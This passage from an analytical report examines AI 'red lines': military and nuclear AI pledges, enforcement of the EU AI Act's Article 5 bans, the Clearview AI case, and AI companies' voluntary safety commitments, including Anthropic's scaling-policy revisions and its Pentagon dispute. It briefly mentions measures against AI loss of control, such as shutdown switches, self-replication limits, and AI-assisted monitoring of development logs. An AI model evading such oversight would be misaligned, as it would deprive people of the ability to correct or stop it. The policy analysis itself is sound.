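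The three governments that had promised human control voted against a resolution that demanded it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to a global regime with centralized control over the technology. The wording of the nuclear resolution probably mattered too. It was a demand, mostly from states without nuclear weapons, and it treated the weapons as temporary. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, also describes the vote as a sign of the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The nuclear powers seem willing to describe their own policy but not to let other states hold them to it.

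### The agreement in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. No item on the list concerns human control of weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also gave a narrower version in the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version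 would rule out a drone that picks its own target, but the second would allow it, because a strike on a single truck is not a major operation. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in either version.

Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. An unwritten agreement can still act as a focal point if both sides understand it the same way. Bessent's two versions suggest that even the American side had not settled on one. The day after the interview, the United States helped keep a commitment to binding rules on autonomous weapons out of the CCW's mandate.

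### Do the nuclear pledges restrain anyone?

A small change to the first section's game gives a case in which a pledge like the one made in Lima would make no difference. Let "building" mean handing the launch decision to a machine. Suppose this is worth 3 to a state if its rival keeps humans in charge and −1 if the rival automates too, because two automatic systems could start a war by accident. Keeping humans in charge is still worth 4 if the rival does the same and 0 if the rival automates. Restraint is therefore worth 1 more than automation whatever the rival does, so the state would keep humans in charge even without a pledge.

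If automation is worth 2 against an automated rival, the result is the original assurance game, in which a state holds back only if *p* is above 2/3 and a believable pledge would be useful. A government might value automation that highly if it feared that a faster enemy would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation.

The Soviet Union had that fear, and in the early 1980s its planners considered a fully automatic system for retaliation but rejected it. They instead built Perimeter, which could detect nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership but left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. This suggests that even a frightened government considers automatic launch not worth the risk. It also supports the view that the American, British, French and Chinese pledges mostly record what each government already wanted. No public evidence shows that any of them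 gave up a plan in order to make its pledge.

But outsiders would know little about an automated launch system. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and most people in the West first heard of it in the 1990s. If a government did automate its launch decision, its rivals might not find out for years, and its pledge would give it cover, as signing the Biological Weapons Convention did for the Soviet Union. The pledges may still have some use at home. In its defense law for 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. An officer or a legislator could cite that policy against a later proposal to weaken the requirement.

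The Lima pledge does not cover the more likely change, in which AI sorts satellite images, estimates whether an attack is real and ranks the possible responses while a human still gives the order. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. He later said that one reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. An officer whose computer had been right every time for years might not have stopped to reason that way, and a human would still formally have made the launch decision.

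## Legal bans on AI practices in Europe and elsewhere

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI practices outright. A company that violates it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, whereas a government that breaks its pledge on autonomous weapons or nuclear launch faces no fixed penalty. The first Article 5 bans have applied since February 2025, but for most of that time hardly any authority could enforce them. This makes them a useful test of a ban with a large penalty but little enforcement.

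### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 applies to anyone who sells a forbidden system in the EU, puts one into service there, or uses one. It originally listed eight bans, and amendments in the summer of 2026 added two. Almost all of them have a condition or an exception.

| Forbidden practice | Main condition or exception |
| --- | --- |
| Manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if significant harm results or is likely |
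| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Only if significant harm results or is likely |
| Social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior or character and treating them worse for it | Only if the treatment is disproportionate or has nothing to do with where the data came from |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
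| Building face databases by scraping the internet or security cameras | Only if the scraping is untargeted |
| Recognizing emotions at work and in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labeling lawfully acquired data sets remains legal |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Police may search for certain victims and serious suspects or avert an imminent threat, with prior authorization |
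| Generating realistic sexual images of an identifiable person | An adult's explicit consent makes it legal |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Consent is no defense |

The Act also leaves out systems that companies sell exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

Some of these red lines existed before the EU made them binding. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), who campaign for AI regulation, trace the bans on social scoring and mass surveillance to a non-binding UNESCO recommendation. This matches the sequence Finnemore and Sikkink describe, in which advocates agree on a standard before it becomes a written rule.

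### Bans without enforcers

The bans, the fines and the powers to investigate took effect at different times.

| Date | What took effect |
| --- | --- |
| February 2, 2025 | The original eight bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Fines for breaking them, and the deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| August 2, 2026 | The authorities' powers to investigate |
| December 2, 2026 | The two added bans |

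The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says Article 5 became enforceable in August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the bans, gives August 2026. The dates differ because the Act's article on fines applied a year before its chapter on supervising the market. During that year, an authority could in principle impose a fine but did not yet have the Act's powers to demand a company's documents or test its system.

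National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5, although the Commission also gained powers over the banned practices in August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Many member states were slow to name theirs. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points in March, seven months after the deadline. By mid-June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that tracks the law, nine states had named both of the authorities the Act requires, twelve had gone part of the way, and six had named none. These counts may overstate states' ability to enforce the bans, since a state can name an authority without giving it staff who understand AI.

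By early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal case under Article 5. One may have opened an investigation without publicizing it, and four months is a short time. Campaigners complained to the British data protection regulator about the face search company Clearview AI in May 2021, and the regulator fined the company a year later. The lack of announced cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody will enforce the bans, but better evidence that companies that obeyed them in the first eighteen months did so without regulators checking on them.

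The Commission cannot say whether the bans have changed anything. When it consulted the member states for its review, most saw no need to change the list and said they had little practical experience to judge it by. The Commission also searched a database of 3,791 AI incidents reported worldwide between January 2024 and May 2025. The entries were often too brief to classify under the Act, so there is no baseline for measuring a decline in forbidden practices.

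### What the amendments changed

In the same review, published in May 2026, the Commission marked systems that make nude images of people as a concern to monitor. Legislators banned them that summer in an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the new bans carry the same maximum fine as the older ones and also cover systems already on the market.

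The Omnibus loosened other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. If people learn from laws in the way McAdams describes, companies could learn from the Omnibus that lawmakers would give way on expensive paperwork but had become stricter about sexual images. Being stricter about sexual images was also easier politically, because no established company wants to defend a tool that makes fake nude images of strangers.

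The postponement delayed the rules for uses of emotion recognition that the AI Act does not ban. An employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions, but a border agency may use it on migrants, because the Act's original ban covers only work and education and other uses are classed as high-risk. Several respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted the ban extended, but the Commission saw no evidence of an immediate need. Until the high-risk rules apply, the Act requires such an agency to do little more than tell people about the system, though data protection law still applies. This resembles the shadow effect that Rosert studies in weapons bans.

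### Did companies change before anyone could fine them?

Between February and August 2025 the bans applied without any fines, but every company knew that fines were coming, so behavior in that period doesn't isolate the law's expressive effects. A firm that dropped emotion recognition in March 2025 could have been responding to the law's message or protecting itself against a penalty of 7 percent of turnover. Funk could separate these motives in Switzerland because the penalty there was one franc and never likely to be more than trivial. Separating them here would require knowing why companies acted.

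There are also few documented cases of a company withdrawing a product because of Article 5. Few companies may have done so, or firms that quietly removed a feature may have seen no reason to publicize having sold it. Some of the bans probably required little of European companies, so their compliance is partly a result of which practices lawmakers chose to ban.

Companies that do change their practices may do so only in Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument by a scholar named Christoph that AI rules may spread to other countries less readily than privacy rules. To comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), firms had to rebuild the systems that handle their data, and then had no good reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. An AI company can sell the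 same model everywhere and vary only the documents that come with it. Others reply that safety measures for the most advanced models work on the model itself, so varying them by market is costly. Christoph's argument seems stronger for Article 5, because a vendor can switch off a forbidden use for European customers and leave it on for everyone else.

A company can also keep a practice and call it something else. PimEyes, a website that finds other pictures of a face that a user uploads, told the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia that it was not a facial recognition provider and used "photo indexing" to compare images. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), which reports the exchange, adds that PimEyes is probably registered in Belize. The company was answering questions about privacy law, not Article 5, but the AI Act's definitions also encourage relabeling.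 The safety exception, for example, gives the seller of a system that reads workers' moods a reason to call it a fatigue monitor. The drafters of the 2026 amendments seem to have anticipated this, since the new bans hold a provider responsible for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as for the purpose it declares.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and charges police forces and other government agencies to search them. In May 2021 campaign groups complained about it to regulators in Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria. According to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, all five found its practices unlawful. Britain fined it more than £7.5 million and Greece €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Solomon and IrpiMedia found that by April 2025 the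 company owed about €100 million in the EU and had paid none of it.

Clearview has no offices or assets in the EU to seize, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European regulator's fine. The Greek authorities sent their fine through the Greek consulate in New York, which reported that nobody from the company had come to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had never expected the money and had chosen the maximum fine as a "strategy of name and shame".

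Fines on companies that European regulators can reach also go unpaid for years. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees many of the largest American technology firms in Europe, has levied about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million. Irish courts have to confirm a fine before it is payable, but a company with a headquarters in Dublin can expect to pay if it loses, whereas Clearview could stay out of Europe.

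The shaming did not stop Clearview. Privacy International at one point put its database at more than 10 billion faces. By September 2024, Fortune (2024) reports, the company claimed more than 50 billion photos, and noyb, an Austrian privacy group, later cited a figure of more than 60 billion. Clearview's main customers are American agencies, including the immigration service, so European disapproval does little to hurt its business with them. Like a state that has never signed a treaty, Clearview denied that the rules applied to it. Its chief legal officer said that the company had no business or customers in the EU and was therefore not subject to the GDPR.

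Its answers on deletion were less consistent. A former chief executive said that the company could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not reveal whether someone is a French citizen. Yet the company told the Hamburg regulator that it had deleted certain data, and according to Sophos, its lawyers told an Illinois court in 2020 that it had blocked photos geotagged in that state.

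Early in 2020, reporters described Clearview as trying to expand into Europe. IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI* reports that by the time of the 2021 complaints, the company said it had never had a contract with an EU customer and was not available to any. Solomon found in 2025 that people in the EU could apparently reach the service only by disguising their location. Clearview gave up the European market, or never entered it, before any of the five regulators had fined it. The law probably contributed to this, and the bad publicity after a *New York Times* exposé in 2020 may have too.

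The law had most of its effect through Clearview's potential customers. When the Dutch regulator fined the company, it also banned the use of its service in the Netherlands and warned organizations that worked with it of "hefty fines". A Dutch police force or shop can be found and fined at home, and has a reputation to protect there. Article 5's ban on untargeted scraping works in a similar way. It may not reach a company that sells nothing in Europe, but it does reach European buyers. It also gives buyers, their lawyers and journalists a shared definition of what to refuse, which serves as a modest focal point backed by a penalty.

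An enforceable Illinois law changed Clearview more within months than the European fines did in years, as Schauer would predict. In 2020, people sued the company under the law, which lets individuals claim damages for misuse of their biometric data. Facebook had agreed to pay $550 million to settle a case under the same law. Clearview promised to cancel its accounts with private companies, according to EPIC's *Under Scrutiny, Clearview Plans to Cancel Accounts With Private Companies* (2020). Firms such as Walmart and Bank of America had used the service.

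Britain is the only European country where Clearview AI has fought the regulator in court. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, partly because Clearview served foreign governments. A higher tribunal reversed most of that ruling in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal began hearing Clearview's appeal on October 19, 2026. Monitoring people's behavior is one of the tests for whether British law applies to a foreign firm, and Clearview denies doing it. Clearview also argues that its work for foreign police falls outside the law, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). Privacy International replied that a private company cannot claim its clients' immunity. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the court an order to delete British data could end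 its business, so the company evidently takes the order seriously.

Campaigners and regulators in Europe have meanwhile begun to pursue Clearview's managers as well as the company. noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face prison, especially if they travel to Europe. The Dutch regulator has investigated whether the company's directors are personally liable. Neither step had produced a conviction, but both threaten executives with penalties they can't avoid by having no office in the EU.

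### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues examined whether other governments are writing similar bans. They studied the EU and 19 countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. None of the 20 has a developer of the most advanced models. They read the laws, guidelines, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of tasks) as of July 30, 2026, and coded every provision on assessing risks, testing models, prohibiting practices and reporting serious incidents. They excluded military uses.

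Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, though prohibitions were binding more often than the rest. Of the 127 prohibitions the study found, 90 forbid a use of AI, such as scoring citizens; 24 forbid a capability, meaning something a system can do regardless of who uses it; and 13 forbid a harmful result. About half of the bans on uses were binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. A regulator can test for a capability before a model is released, but usually enforces a ban on a use after someone has broken it.

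Absolute bans, which allow no exceptions, were less likely than other prohibitions to specify how breaches would be detected. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 named no means of detection, compared with about half of the other prohibitions. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or reputation, while conditional bans belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors. Of all 127 prohibitions, 56 percent did not indicate who would notice a breach. Texts that did address detection most often left the regulated party to monitor itself, and only about eight prohibitions named an outside monitor.

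These figures describe what the texts contain, not what happens in practice. Criminal laws against murder don't specify a detection mechanism either, and police still find murderers. The lack of one matters less for a ban on sexual deepfakes, where a victim often discovers the image and complains, than for a ban on social scoring, where a person may never learn why a claim was refused. It matters most for bans on capabilities, because a dangerous ability inside a model has no victim until someone uses it. One of the report's five contributors also works for The Future Society, which helps lead a campaign for global red lines, but a campaigner would be unlikely to invent the finding that existing bans are a poor basis for such an agreement.

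Rules on loss of control, the risk that people cannot correct or shut down an AI system, show why the bans would coordinate governments badly. An ethics code in the United Arab Emirates forbids AI to hurt or deceive people autonomously. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a switch that stops the system at once. India's guidelines require a human to approve critical actions, and the EU's voluntary code for model developers sets out when a company should not proceed. No two share a threshold. McAdams and Nadler hold that a rule works as a focal point only if people read it the same way, but a developer trying to meet everyone's expectations here would find four different sets of them.

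A rule that is not legally binding can still influence companies. A Japanese expert the team interviewed said that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A Canadian expert said that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major developers have not signed it. The list of signatories is public, so companies can see who has not signed. Each expert's view is one person's judgment, but both fit the idea that whether companies follow an unenforced rule depends on what they expect other companies to do.

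## AI companies' own red lines

Several AI companies have publicly promised not to build certain things, or to hold back a model that becomes too dangerous. These promises are easier to drop than treaties. Finland had to give six months' notice before leaving the mine ban, whereas Google dropped its weapons pledge by rewriting a web page. The company usually writes the promise, judges whether it has kept it, and can change it without asking anyone. Its main reason to keep the promise is the harm it would suffer from breaking it.

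### Military work at Google and OpenAI

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Google let the contract lapse and wrote AI principles in response. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

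The pledge affected Google more than the Pentagon. That October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* notes that the pledge set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, and Maven continued with other contractors. The pledge covered weapons, not military customers in general, so Google could take a share of a later Pentagon cloud contract in 2022.

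On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. The company instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that a spokesperson, when asked for an explanation, sent a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. That argument gives Google a reason to work on weapons for democratic governments, but it doesn't explain why the company removed the surveillance clause, which ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms.

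AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. Employees also had less leverage than in 2018. In April 2024, Google had fired about fifty people over protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Outsiders can't tell how much either fact mattered, but a pledge made to calm employees was probably weaker once Google no longer feared them.

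OpenAI's change was smaller and came earlier. Until January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses by name. The Intercept reported that OpenAI had deleted those words while keeping a ban on using its tools to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon, fit its mission. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defenses against drones.

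An outsider could have checked OpenAI's old rule against a list of its customers, but checking the new one requires knowing what a customer does with the model, which is often secret for military customers.

### Grading the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on topics including outside testing, labeling AI-generated content and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to find out whether the companies kept them. It turns the commitments into a rubric and scores each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

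OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was a little over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. On the commitment to protect model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and a company with excellent security may have good reason to keep quiet about it. The leading developers' high scores may partly be a selection effect, since those companies had helped shape the commitments and were already doing some of what they promised. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior.

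The researchers blame the design of the commitments as well as the companies. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance, and the wording was often so vague that it was unclear what a company had to do, which made it a poor focal point. The White House seems to have learned from this, since its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent follow some of the researchers' recommendations.

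At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, many of them the same ones, went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks defining the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and the largest Western developers have. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because it applies only after a company has declared its own model too dangerous. The better test is what companies did to their frameworks as their models approached the limits.

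### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter protections against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said the levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. By the spring of 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed stopgaps that reduced the risk to acceptable levels if the company could not immediately put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place.

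The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct. In a post explaining a later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic might have built something similar anyway, since any AI company has commercial and legal reasons to avoid helping a terrorist. But it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 while unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, and a company looking for an excuse to wait could have cited that uncertainty. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, which is how Finnemore and Sikkink would expect a norm to begin to spread.

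On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0.

| Subject | Before 2026 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards fall behind the models | No promise to pause alone; some commitments apply if rivals make matching efforts |
| Help with known types of chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
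| More dangerous capabilities | Stricter levels, mostly undefined | Goals for Anthropic, and tougher recommendations for the whole industry |
| Reporting | A report on safeguards in May 2025 | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, and even a laboratory trial of biological risk gave ambiguous results, by which time newer models had appeared. Second, the US government had turned against regulation. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research organization RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

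These reasons rest on the argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore promises to follow its recommendations for the industry only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A state in the assurance game from the first section should act the same way, holding back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

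Other companies had already adopted similar conditions. In 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the leading developers waiting for evidence of one another's restraint that no inspector exists to provide.

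Critics objected mainly to how Anthropic had presented the old promise. In a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that the company was responsible for that impression. The post adds that the policy had always let Anthropic revise it, and that earlier versions included a warning that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments.

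Anthropic has a good defense based on the text. But for more than two years it got credit for a firmer promise than it was prepared to keep, which gave it mild cover. The company now openly states what it won't do alone, so the new version gives it less cover. The new version also removed the pause before the company, by its own account, had reached the higher levels, when a pause would have been most expensive.

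Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, effective July 8, as the current policy, the ninth version in less than three years. One later amendment changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 had set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

### What Anthropic did at its threshold

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes Anthropic's revised threshold. Anthropic meets it if a model could replace all its research staff at competitive cost. The company also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling of the normal pace of improvement in AI capabilities, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

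In the paperwork for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In its first filing, on October 26, 2026, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

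The decision was close. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and used its figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought the company might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned against that view. Outsiders can't check the November decision because Anthropic has withheld the forecasts behind it.

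Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its plan for this point was to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior, assess its models' alignment systematically, and become better than its paid outside testers at finding holes in its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had already met the last goal for its biological weapons safeguards on October 6, almost three months early.

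On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced steps that went beyond these plans. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists them:

- Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next models. The work was due to start in November and will now begin in January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more.
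- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve.
- It began moving more than 100 technical staff, including senior leaders of its capabilities work, to alignment, security and safeguards.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve later ones.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

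These steps are the best evidence that a company will slow down without being forced to. A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the first filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But the threshold may not have caused the change. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already called for slower progress, and Amodei now wanted Congress to impose a speed limit on the whole industry. A voluntary delay makes his case more persuasive.

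The steps also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can see whether Anthropic releases a model, but the training delay and the 14-day wait happen inside the company. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and they might notice a breach. The release pause was probably a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because Anthropic had just released its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

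An earlier episode is a reason for caution about such announcements. In June, Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within the same two weeks, both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock market listings.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits on military use is the clearest case of a company accepting losses to keep a promise. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in later negotiations the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

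After the talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors on Pentagon work. Because the department had relied on two separate laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's decision.

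On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Pentagon had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

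The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A customer's promise to respect a red line means little if the supplier can't enforce it, but enforcing it requires some control over the customer's systems. A military will resist that control whether or not it plans to cross the line, so the Pentagon's refusal to accept the limits is weak evidence that it wanted to cross them.

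The $200 million contract mattered little to Anthropic's finances. It was about 0.15 percent of the company's cash, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion based on its listing documents. The designation was a bigger threat, because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon and might find it simpler to avoid Claude, but Anthropic still kept its limits. Amodei has repeatedly said that the company gave up revenue for its principles, and in this case outsiders can see that it did.

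Within hours of the break, at the end of February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out using them for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Critics, including some of its own employees, doubted that the wording ruled out these uses. OpenAI then added explicit language against surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

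Anthropic's stand led the Pentagon to change suppliers, much as the cluster munitions ban sent buyers to other sellers. It also seems to have influenced the new supplier, OpenAI, which would have had less reason to advertise or tighten its limits on surveillance and weapons if Anthropic had not just lost a contract over the same two issues.

### Staff, investors and the law

Amodei believes that competition for staff spreads responsible behavior. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he says, then "become much more interested" in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. But the same mechanism worked at Google in 2018, because a company that depends on a few thousand sought-after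 specialists has to care what they think.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises two objections. Job candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practices they think it wants to hear about, which may give rivals a false impression of what recruits value. By competing to lead the industry, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully. If its safety standards are too low, as Mowshowitz thinks, making other companies match them does little to make up for the extra speed.

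A company that breaks a promise can also lose allies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. The people most disappointed by the February rewrite were among those who had followed the policy most closely, so Anthropic loses some of the outsiders best able to notice the next change when it loses their trust.

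Investors give Anthropic reasons both to avoid a longer delay and to be candid. In Mowshowitz's reading of the listing documents, Anthropic makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A longer delay would put that plan at risk. But the listing also produced the most candid public statements about the threshold. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, and Anthropic's account of its own acceleration became franker with each version between October 26 and November 10.

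Anthropic's shareholders will have limited power to reverse or force a costly safety decision. Under the structure described in the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its public purpose against profit. This arrangement protects the company's promises from investors, but the founders can still change them.

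State law has started to make some of the companies' safety commitments enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic addresses the law through its Frontier Compliance Framework. Its more ambitious promises are in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can still amend whenever it likes.

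## Proposed bans on superintelligence and other dangerous capabilities

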